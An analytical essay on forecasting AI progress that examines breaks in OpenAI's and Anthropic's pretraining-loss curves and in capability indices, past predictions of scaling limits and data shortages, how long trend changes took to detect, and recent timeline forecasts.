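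The size of the break also depends on which models are included. METR fitted its line to all of OpenAI's models, including the many that were no better than GPT-4o. A forecaster might instead track the company's lowest loss to date, which fell from 0.99 in late 2022 to 0.876 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 0.05 a year. It fell at about the same rate from there to METR's fitted value of 0.78 in November 2026. Extending the line from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.5 would have given 0.79 for that month.

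That success depends heavily on the starting point. A line from GPT-4 through GPT-4.5 falls by only 0.017 a year and misses by 0.07. Still, the comparison shows how much of the apparent break comes from a period when OpenAI released models built on weaker base models than its best one. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the early part of the rapid fall only returned to a level OpenAI had already reached.

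The 13 points probably also represent fewer than 13 independent observations. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, most likely because OpenAI built all three on the same base model or closely related ones. Counting such models separately makes the evidence for the flat stretch look stronger than it is.

### Anthropic's series

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan published a similar curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan is the company's chief science officer and was the lead author of the 2020 study of scaling laws. His curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models, and its lowest point is for a system that Anthropic uses only internally.

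The heights of the two curves can't be compared, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Units matter even when the text is identical. Suppose one company's tokeniser divides a passage into 1,000 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, or 900 in total. If another company's tokeniser divides the same passage into 900 tokens, a model that predicted the passage equally well, giving it the same overall probability, would have an average loss of 1.00. The choice of text matters too, since code contains many brackets and repeated names that are easy to guess, which lowers the loss.

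The shapes of the loss curves are more informative. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If so, the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve reflects the company's unusually poor progress before 2026 as well as an unusually good year for the industry.

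Anthropic also disclosed, Faisal reports, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. Better methods had contributed more to the models' performance, and raw compute less, than those outsiders believed. Anyone who fitted a scaling curve to Claude's performance using the public estimates would have had the wrong inputs.

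### Different capabilities at the same loss

Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150 on its own version. The figures below come from Faisal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3.

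| Model | Released | Base loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have the same base loss, but they are 22 points apart on the index, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The extra capability came mostly from RL and from the longer reasoning that RL made useful, neither of which affects the base loss. Epoch AI's own version of the index puts o3 at 147, with an interval from about 145 to 149, so there is definitely a gap, but its exact size is uncertain.

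Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 is evidence that lower loss helps, since it beat GPT-4o by 10 points without being trained to reason at length. But o1 had already scored higher than GPT-4.5 with a worse base model, so even a perfect forecast of OpenAI's loss for 2025 would have been little help in predicting what its best models could do.

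### The acceleration of 2024

Frontier models improved slowly after GPT-4, which led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after March 2023. The next longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. The index began growing roughly twice as fast around the middle or end of 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

Growth in METR's time horizon sped up as well. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, using updated data, puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for models from 2024 onward, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR had suspected an acceleration in its first report, but only six models supported it.

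METR's time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. METR estimates how long each task takes by timing people, but some tasks have only a few successful human attempts and others have none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A consistent error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, since multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

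In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration was real by checking which curves would have best forecast capability. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, to each of four measures of capability. It scored the curves by hindcasts like Farmer and Lafond's, mainly of the next six months. Accurate hindcasts are better evidence than a close fit to all the data at once.

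Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times faster. The conclusion held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four different ways, for instance by including every major release instead of only those that set a record.

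Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, though, so the test could not settle how fast progress was going or whether it was still speeding up. A hyperbola and a pair of straight lines may give similar forecasts for the next six months but very different ones for the next three years.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. Models taking this benchmark get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their RL at such restricted conditions. It also warns that only about a year of data predates the reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

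The three measures that sped up are weighted toward programming and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be. We should expect a smaller acceleration, or possibly none, on work that is hard to check automatically.

### Why the capability indices did not bend in 2026

In 2024 capability growth sped up while OpenAI's loss barely changed. In 2026 the reverse seems to have happened. METR finds no break around February 2026 in either the ECI or the MCI, its own index of abilities relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

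GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.027 lower than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, METR's fitted fall in loss of 0.117 from February to November 2026 would add 43 points, more than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The rate is unreliable because it comes from only two models, whose later training also differed. But even a quarter of that gain, on top of what RL was already adding, should have been noticeable.

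On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a tentative explanation in a note, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores even when base loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in their balance of the two abilities. The ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so both abilities affect the scores. METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

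The explanation easily accounts for 2024, when OpenAI taught its models to reason at length on top of a base model that hardly changed. For it to account for 2026 too, gains from better use of tokens would have to slow at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up, and by enough to keep the total on its earlier trend. That could happen because researchers and compute moved from reasoning to pretraining, because OpenAI had already made the easiest gains from reasoning, or by coincidence.

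Researchers could test the idea by giving every model the same small allowance of output tokens. If the idea is right, scores should then follow base loss more closely, with little progress between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and a clear jump in 2026. The flat result for WeirdML V2 weakly supports this, because the benchmark's five attempts limit how much a model can gain by working longer. But Epoch AI published that result in April, too early to include most of the 2026 models.

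Growth in the indices may also have sped up by less than METR can detect. Epoch AI's intervals for individual frontier models are often 3 to 6 points wide. If growth had risen from 16 to 22 points a year in February 2026, the index would have been only 4.5 points above the old trend by November. Doubling the pace would have added 12 points, which would be much harder to miss. The data are therefore evidence against a large acceleration in capability, but provide little evidence for or against a modest one.

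Benchmarks may also be too easy or too narrow to measure what changed. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. An index built from questions with known answers is a poor measure of the ability to solve problems that nobody had solved before. The lower loss may therefore reflect real progress that the indices missed, although RL and long reasoning could have contributed as much to the results as the better base model did.

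### Rival readings of the break in loss

The least dramatic explanation of the 2026 break is that OpenAI caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements together and then used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, which is long enough for another very large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three or four months. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain.

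OpenAI's lowest loss to date fell by about 0.05 a year both before and after GPT-4.5, which supports gw's account. So does the contrast with Anthropic, whose loss had not stalled and whose curve bends less. But the account holds only if the old slope of 0.022 reflected a temporary failure. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have known about the failure, because people in the industry discussed it widely, but would have had to guess when it would end.

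AI systems may have begun to speed up the research itself. This would matter more than a backlog of delayed work, because a backlog runs out, while faster research could continue or compound. Coding agents improved a great deal in late 2025, which fits the timing. But if AI assistance were the main cause, other companies with comparable agents should show a similar bend at a similar time, and Anthropic's is weaker. Pachocki expects the largest effect later. According to Lorica, he thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

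The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a related doubt about capability in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, before OpenAI released its losses. The ECI's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, but their slope also roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people credited this later speedup to coding agents, but nobody had proposed that explanation for OpenAI's because agents in 2024 were not good enough.

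If each company sped up once, the simplest explanation is that both adopted large-scale RL for reasoning and Anthropic did so later. A doubling in late 2025 would then need no new cause. The data for each company are sparse, so the two breaks may look more alike than they are, but the argument is a useful warning for anyone fitting a line to the industry's best model at each date. When the lead passes from one company to another, that line can bend or stay straight for reasons unrelated to how fast either company is improving.

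The same reasoning applies to loss, where OpenAI was the company that fell behind and then sped up. If companies made one-off improvements at different times, that would explain why each company's curves have breaks while the ECI as a whole has stayed fairly straight since 2024.

The break may also be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser divided the test code into 3 per cent fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be 0.94 in the new units. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would then be about 0.035 instead of 0.007, so the curve would flatten less.

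However, a tokeniser change in 2024 can't explain a fall in loss in 2026. A second change could cut the loss from 0.90 to 0.78 without better predictions only if the new tokeniser split the same code into 15 per cent more tokens, and companies usually change tokenisers to use fewer. A switch would also lower the curve only once, whereas OpenAI's loss fell across several models.

Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve came from the test, partly because newer models are trained with more emphasis on code. A model trained on more code will improve faster on code than on ordinary prose, so a test set made of code would exaggerate its general progress. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out set is small. Chance probably doesn't explain the curve's shape, because every model is tested on the same passages and an unusually easy passage lowers all their losses together. Systematic bias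 is a greater risk with a small set drawn from one company's code, for instance if later training data contained more code written in the same style.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), measured the losses of openly available models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and his results hardly depended on which he used. This makes it less likely that code alone produced the break, but Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models, so his data would not show any bias peculiar to OpenAI's codebase.

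These readings imply different losses for the next few years. The table starts from METR's fitted loss of 0.78 in November 2026. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, so the last column gives the date when loss would reach 0.70 at each pace.

| Pace that continues | Fall per year | Loss in November 2027 | Reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's fit since February 2026 | 0.156 | 0.62 | May 2027 |
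| OpenAI's lowest losses since GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.73 | Mid-2028 |
| METR's fit before 2026 | 0.022 | 0.76 | Mid-2030 |

If AI-assisted research is the cause, loss should follow the top row or fall faster. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the pace should drop towards the middle row once the backlog is gone. The backlog explanation is better supported at present, because it is based on known events at OpenAI and also explains why Anthropic's curve bends less. AI may also have helped, but nine months of data from a few models is too little to measure how much.

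### How well loss predicts benchmark scores

Equal reductions in loss can raise benchmark scores by very different amounts. On a 20-step task where any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time. A small improvement in prediction can therefore produce a large gain on long tasks and almost none on easy ones, where scores are already near the maximum. Average loss also covers every token, including the many that don't affect whether an answer is right.

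A model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. The model may raise the probability of the right option from 20 to 30 per cent and still get the question wrong if the probability of a wrong option rises from 15 to 35 per cent.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how scores changed with pretraining loss across 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, scores got worse as loss fell, jumped suddenly, went up and down, or were too noisy to show any trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could completely alter the relationship between loss and scores. The models were small, and some tasks were probably too hard for any of them, so larger models might behave more regularly. Even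 so, the study gives strong reason to be wary of predicting scores on a particular benchmark from loss.

An index that averages many benchmarks smooths out much of this irregularity. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He corrected their base losses for differences between tokenisers, then predicted each model's ECI score from its loss and release date. These two variables together explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

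Among models with the same base loss, later releases scored higher, by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the rate of improvement at a fixed loss was 52 per cent of the total rate (interval 35 to 75 per cent). A forecaster who knew these models' future losses would still have to predict about half of their improvement from other evidence.

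The high R² largely reflects a comparison between big and small models, because the models differ enormously in size and large models have both lower losses and higher scores. It doesn't prove that lowering a given model's loss would raise its score as much as the fitted line implies. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models changed the result more than other checks did, although the 52 per cent estimate stayed within the error bars.

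The split at the closed frontier has been less even. From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose 22 points in eleven months with no change in loss, or about 24 points a year. The Claude Sonnet models gained about 15 points a year at nearly constant loss from June 2024 to February 2025. Both rates are well above Ivanov's estimate of 6.9 points a year, probably because they include the arrival of large-scale RL, whereas every model in his sample could already reason at length. Ivanov doubts that his estimate would hold if developers stopped improving pretraining and put all their effort into later training and inference. A shortage of pretraining data could push developers that way, which would probably raise the share of progress that comes without lower loss.

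## How soon forecasters noticed the breaks

It took between nine months and almost four years for somebody to notice each of the five AI breaks in the table. This lag runs from the month when the trend changed, as far as anyone can tell in hindsight, to the first published figure for the change.

| Break | Data turned | First said in public | First quantified in public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
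| End of the compute trend in OpenAI's "AI and Compute" | October 2017 | April 2021 | April 2021 | 42 months |
| Slowdown in pretraining gains after GPT-4 | March 2023 | November 2024 | November 2026 | 44 months |
| Acceleration in capability | April 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | 11 months |
| Acceleration in Anthropic's models | October 2025 | April 2026 | November 2026 | 13 months |
| Acceleration in OpenAI's loss | February 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 | 9 months |

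Some of these dates are judgement calls. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote about diminishing returns in April 2024, but press reports in November were the first to cite a developer's unreleased model. In December 2024 the AI researcher François Chollet called the scores of OpenAI's o3 a step change. In March 2025 METR published a first, tentative estimate of the acceleration, based on six models. Epoch AI ran a fuller test, on more models and with data up to December 2025, and dated the break to April 2024, about 20 months earlier. If the break instead came in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, METR's estimate followed it by six months.

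The lags look shorter for recent breaks, possibly only because the table can't yet include breaks that take long to notice. For example, if a curve broke in 2025 and outsiders need four years to find out, that break would still be missing.

### The compute trend of 2018

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon. The largest run on their chart, at about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, was for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system DeepMind announced in October 2017. If the trend had continued, the largest run of May 2020 would have used more than 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, which OpenAI described that month, used about twice as much.

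The trend had probably ended before OpenAI published it. Alexander Lyzhov pointed out the gap in April 2021 on the forum LessWrong. AlphaGo Zero was probably an outlier, which would have made the earlier growth look faster than it was.

In a January 2022 report also called *AI and Compute*, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that cost, chip supply and the difficulty of splitting one model among many processors all ruled out such fast growth. The arithmetic supports them on cost. If the largest run of 2018 cost $5 million, four more years at OpenAI's pace would multiply the compute by about 18,000. Even if computing per dollar doubled every two and a half years, the largest run of 2022 would cost about $29 billion.

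Lohn and Musser concluded that the next decade of progress could not rely on compute alone. They were right that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, but adding more could still bring a lot of progress. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. A reader who took the end of the 3.4-month trend to mean the end of scaling would not have expected the largest models of the next four years.

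### Forecasts that text would run out

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known forecast of a data shortage in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). They compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of text that people had written. They forecast that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026, with a central estimate around 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In a 2024 revision, they expected developers to start using the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

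Two findings led to the revision. Carefully filtered web pages trained models at least as well as books and papers, which made the stock of good text about five times larger. Developers could also train models on the same text several times with little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. With other changes, the estimated stock rose from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. This thirtyfold increase delayed the expected date by only about four years, because developers were using two to three times as much text each year.

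The first forecast failed. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the 2022 estimate of all high-quality text, and later models kept improving. Hubbert made a very similar error about American oil.

The revised forecast is still unresolved. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them written by other models. Reaching 300 trillion would take an eightfold increase from there. Developers would reach it in early 2027 if datasets triple every year, or in late 2027 if they grow at the pace between Llama 3 and Qwen3. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their token counts, so they may be closer. OpenAI's loss fell fastest in 2026, the first year of the revised interval. That is good evidence that scarcity had not yet stopped progress in pretraining, but weak evidence of how much fresh text was left.

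In June 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected on their blog, AI Snake Oil, to predicting a date when training text would run out. They argued that there is always more text, but each additional amount costs more. Even YouTube's 150 billion minutes of video would yield far fewer than 15 trillion tokens, because so much of it is music, still images or game footage. On this view, forecasters should expect text to become more expensive rather than run out. That forecast is harder to score than a date, but it seems closer to what has happened so far.

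### Claims that scaling had hit a wall

In March 2022, Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. His best argument is that scaling laws are only observed regularities, which may stop holding, and that they describe how well a model predicts text. Users also need truthfulness and reliable reasoning, where he saw much less improvement. He thought deep learning might already be near diminishing returns and wanted researchers to combine it with older methods that manipulate symbols.

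The prediction was badly timed, because GPT-4 appeared a year later. The complaint about reliability lasted longer, and many later gains did come from letting models use tools such as calculators and program checkers.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a stronger case in 2024. They also pointed out that the laws cover only prediction error, and that no similar law covers which new abilities appear at which scale. If models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data, more data eventually stops helping. They compared language models with processors and passenger aircraft, whose speeds stopped rising when companies decided that more speed wasn't worth the cost. Such a decision can't be predicted from a trend line. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence.

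This last claim remains untested, because developers never relied on scaling alone. The two were also right that companies faced pressure to make models smaller. They named code as a domain where self-generated training might work, and much of the later RL succeeded there. But if a trend line contains no clue that a plateau is near, it isn't evidence for a plateau either. Their argument justifies wide uncertainty about the next few years, though many readers took it as a forecast of stagnation.

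In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The same month, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. In a talk that December, Sutskever said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing but there was only one internet to train on.

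OpenAI's own figures largely support the claim about pretraining for that period. Raschka takes the same data to show that pretraining never plateaued, and GPT-4.5 is good evidence for his view, since a larger model did reach a lower loss. The two readings are compatible. Scaling still worked when OpenAI did it, but its main models gained very little from it for almost three years, as Mowshowitz observed. The reports fit Anthropic less well, because its loss kept falling.

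Sutskever's talk named agents, machine-generated data and inference-time compute as possible successors to pretraining. Many people still inferred that AI progress as a whole would stall, which he hadn't said and which was wrong. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo concluded more carefully that companies were moving to other methods, and warned that laws then in preparation still assumed that capability came from larger pretraining runs.

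The release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 revived the alarm. The model was OpenAI's largest and very expensive to use, yet it scored below o1 on the capability index. The strongest sceptical argument was therefore that a developer who can get more for its money from RL has little reason to pay for a giant pretraining run. OpenAI seems to have agreed when it built GPT-5. None of this showed that larger pretraining runs had stopped lowering the loss.

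The table compares the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index at the time of each alarm with the highest score a year later. The final figure comes from a slightly newer version of the index.

| Alarm | Best score then | Best score a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022 | 110 | 119 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2024 | 132 | 149 |
| Press reports, November 2024 | 136 | 150 |
| Reception of GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 142 | 156 |

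GPT-4 scored 126 but missed the first row's cut-off by a few days. The early scores are very uncertain, but none of the four alarms was followed by a year of stagnation. The last three came while the index was growing faster than it ever had. Sceptics were watching pretraining, but most of the gains at the time came from other sources.

The latest warning came on 10 November 2026 from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts for an assessment every five years. Constantin (2026) summarises the panel's view in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the previous five years, but says that developers are now short of new, high-quality data and that frontier compute costs too much. It expects the main advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models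 and longer reasoning instead.

Twelve days later, OpenAI published loss figures that showed the fastest fall on record. That counts against any suggestion that pretraining had stopped producing gains. It doesn't refute the panel's point about inputs, because better algorithms can also lower the loss. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less compute than outsiders had estimated gives the panel some support. The panel's forecast is too recent to score.

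### Data that outsiders could not see

The panel could not have used OpenAI's curve because OpenAI had kept it private. Once it was public, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham needed two days to fit it, so nearly all of the nine-month lag was spent waiting for the data.

OpenAI's staff had been watching this measure for much longer. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the company's recorded discussion of that model, quotes a researcher calling the internal codebase their best test text. The researcher says the team jokes that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). That was in April 2025, 19 months before publication. Pachocki explains part of the delay by acknowledging that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Kaplan likewise says developers rarely share such data, and published Anthropic's curve only after OpenAI had published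 its own.

Even an outsider who gets access may be unable to share what they learn. METR studied Anthropic's internal models for its November report, but Anthropic let it publish very little of the underlying data. The lags in the first table therefore measure how long each break took to become public knowledge. Somebody inside a company probably knew about each pretraining break much sooner.

There were public clues, but they were easy to misread. One was the absence of GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023, according to Epoch AI. Another was the common talk, which gw cites, that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled.

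### How scatter hides a change of slope

Noise would delay detection even if developers published everything. In a hypothetical example, a capability index rises by 7 points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year. Developers release a frontier model every two months, and each model's score varies randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. A forecaster fits a line with one bend and checks whether the slope clearly increases at the bend.

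A change of two standard errors might be convincing if the forecaster already suspects a particular date. A sensible threshold is closer to three if they have to search for the date, because checking many dates makes it much more likely that one will show a bend by chance.

| Months since the slope doubled | Distance above the old line | Expected change, in standard errors | Chance of detection, date known | Chance of detection, date unknown |
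|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 points | 1.0 | 15% | 2% |
| 8 | 4.7 points | 2.0 | 49% | 15% |
| 12 | 7.0 points | 2.9 | 80% | 44% |
| 18 | 10.5 points | 4.0 | 98% | 84% |

After four months there are only two new models, and they are barely further from the old line than an ordinary model might be. Even after a full year of progress at twice the old rate, a forecaster who doesn't know when the change happened has less than a 50% chance of detecting it.

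Real data are sparser than this. Epoch AI's test of the 2024 acceleration used 17 record-setting models from four years, or about one every three months. The estimated slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, a factor of 1.85, but the 90 per cent interval for that factor ran from 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the date of the break covered 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024. By one standard measure, the data were 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one. Someone who started with odds of four to one against a break would have ended up only about 59 per cent sure there was one.

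Forecasters can also disagree about what kind of break occurred. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the points also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. A jump followed by a smaller speed-up gives lower forecasts than a sharp change of slope, and the gap widens every year.

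Adding two companies' revenues together can create a bend in the growth trend that neither company shows alone. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster largely because Anthropic's share of it rose.

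### How often a curve breaks

Epoch AI's capability index and OpenAI's loss in METR's fit each had one clear break in four years of data, which puts r, the rate of breaks per year, at roughly 0.25. At that rate, the chance that a curve keeps its slope is exp(−0.25), or 78 per cent, over one year and exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent, over two.

One event is very little to estimate a rate from. A 90 per cent interval for r runs from about 0.01 to 1.2 breaks a year, which puts the chance of one more year's continuation anywhere between 31 and 99 per cent. The uncertainty also lowers the best estimate. A forecaster who starts by treating every rate as equally likely, then sees one break in T years, should put the chance of t more years without a break at

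(T/(T + t))²

With T = 4, that is 64 per cent for one year and 44 per cent for two.

Slow detection lowers the estimate further. If a break usually takes about a year to notice, nobody can yet say whether the latest year contained one, so the record is one break in three years, not four. The count also depends on what qualifies as a break. OpenAI's loss fell quickly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 before it flattened, and counting that slowdown gives two breaks in four years instead of one.

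| How the forecaster counts | Slope lasts one year | Slope lasts two years |
|---|---|---|
| One break in four years | 78% | 61% |
| One break in three years that anyone can check | 72% | 51% |
| One break in four years, with an uncertain rate | 64% | 44% |
| Two breaks in four years | 61% | 37% |

Selection could bias these figures in either direction. People write about curves that broke, which makes breaks look common. But forecasters also prefer to extend curves that have been straight for a while, and nobody examines most of the others closely enough to find a break. The two series are not independent, because OpenAI's models had a large part in both. In nostalgebraist's analysis by company, breaks at two companies produced only one clear bend in the industry's frontier, so it is unclear whether to count one break or two.

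Progress can speed up when a trend breaks. The capability break of 2024 and the loss break of 2026 were both accelerations, so a forecaster who expected the old trend to break and therefore predicted less progress would have been wrong both times.

### How forecasters revised and scored

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting tournament on benchmark scores for June 2022. The median forecast for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 12.7 per cent, but the best model reached 50.3 per cent. For MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, forecasters expected 57.1 per cent and the result was 67.5 per cent.

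The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions. When the institute scored the early results in 2025, it found that superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10 per cent to what happened on four AI questions, and experts about 25 per cent. The median superforecaster expected AI to achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

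Forecasters in both tournaments underestimated progress, but optimistic forecasters have overestimated it. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, graded its own predictions for that year and found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as forecast. It had already lengthened its timelines at the end of 2025, largely because its new model predicted a smaller speedup in research from AI.

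*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reversed course and moved Kokotajlo's median date for its main milestone, the automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he now thought an automated coder needed a horizon of one year instead of three, measured at 80 per cent reliability. At the new pace, the shorter required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

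By August the group had lost some confidence in the time horizon, because nobody knew which horizon would correspond to full automation or whether the trend should steepen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added forecasts based on AI developers' revenue and on how much AI sped up their programmers, but the forecast dates hardly changed.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their forecasts much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4 per cent. All of them now expected AI that could replace the best human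 AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of it arriving before 2029.

Their methods still gave dates more than a year apart. The full model, restricted to futures that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027, while extending programmers' own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028. The earliest dates depend most on METR's guess about the cause, and EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence for it. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI, there is less reason to expect the pace to keep increasing. That would weaken the update but not undo it, because one of the group's simpler methods still gives a date in 2027 even though it assumes no further acceleration.
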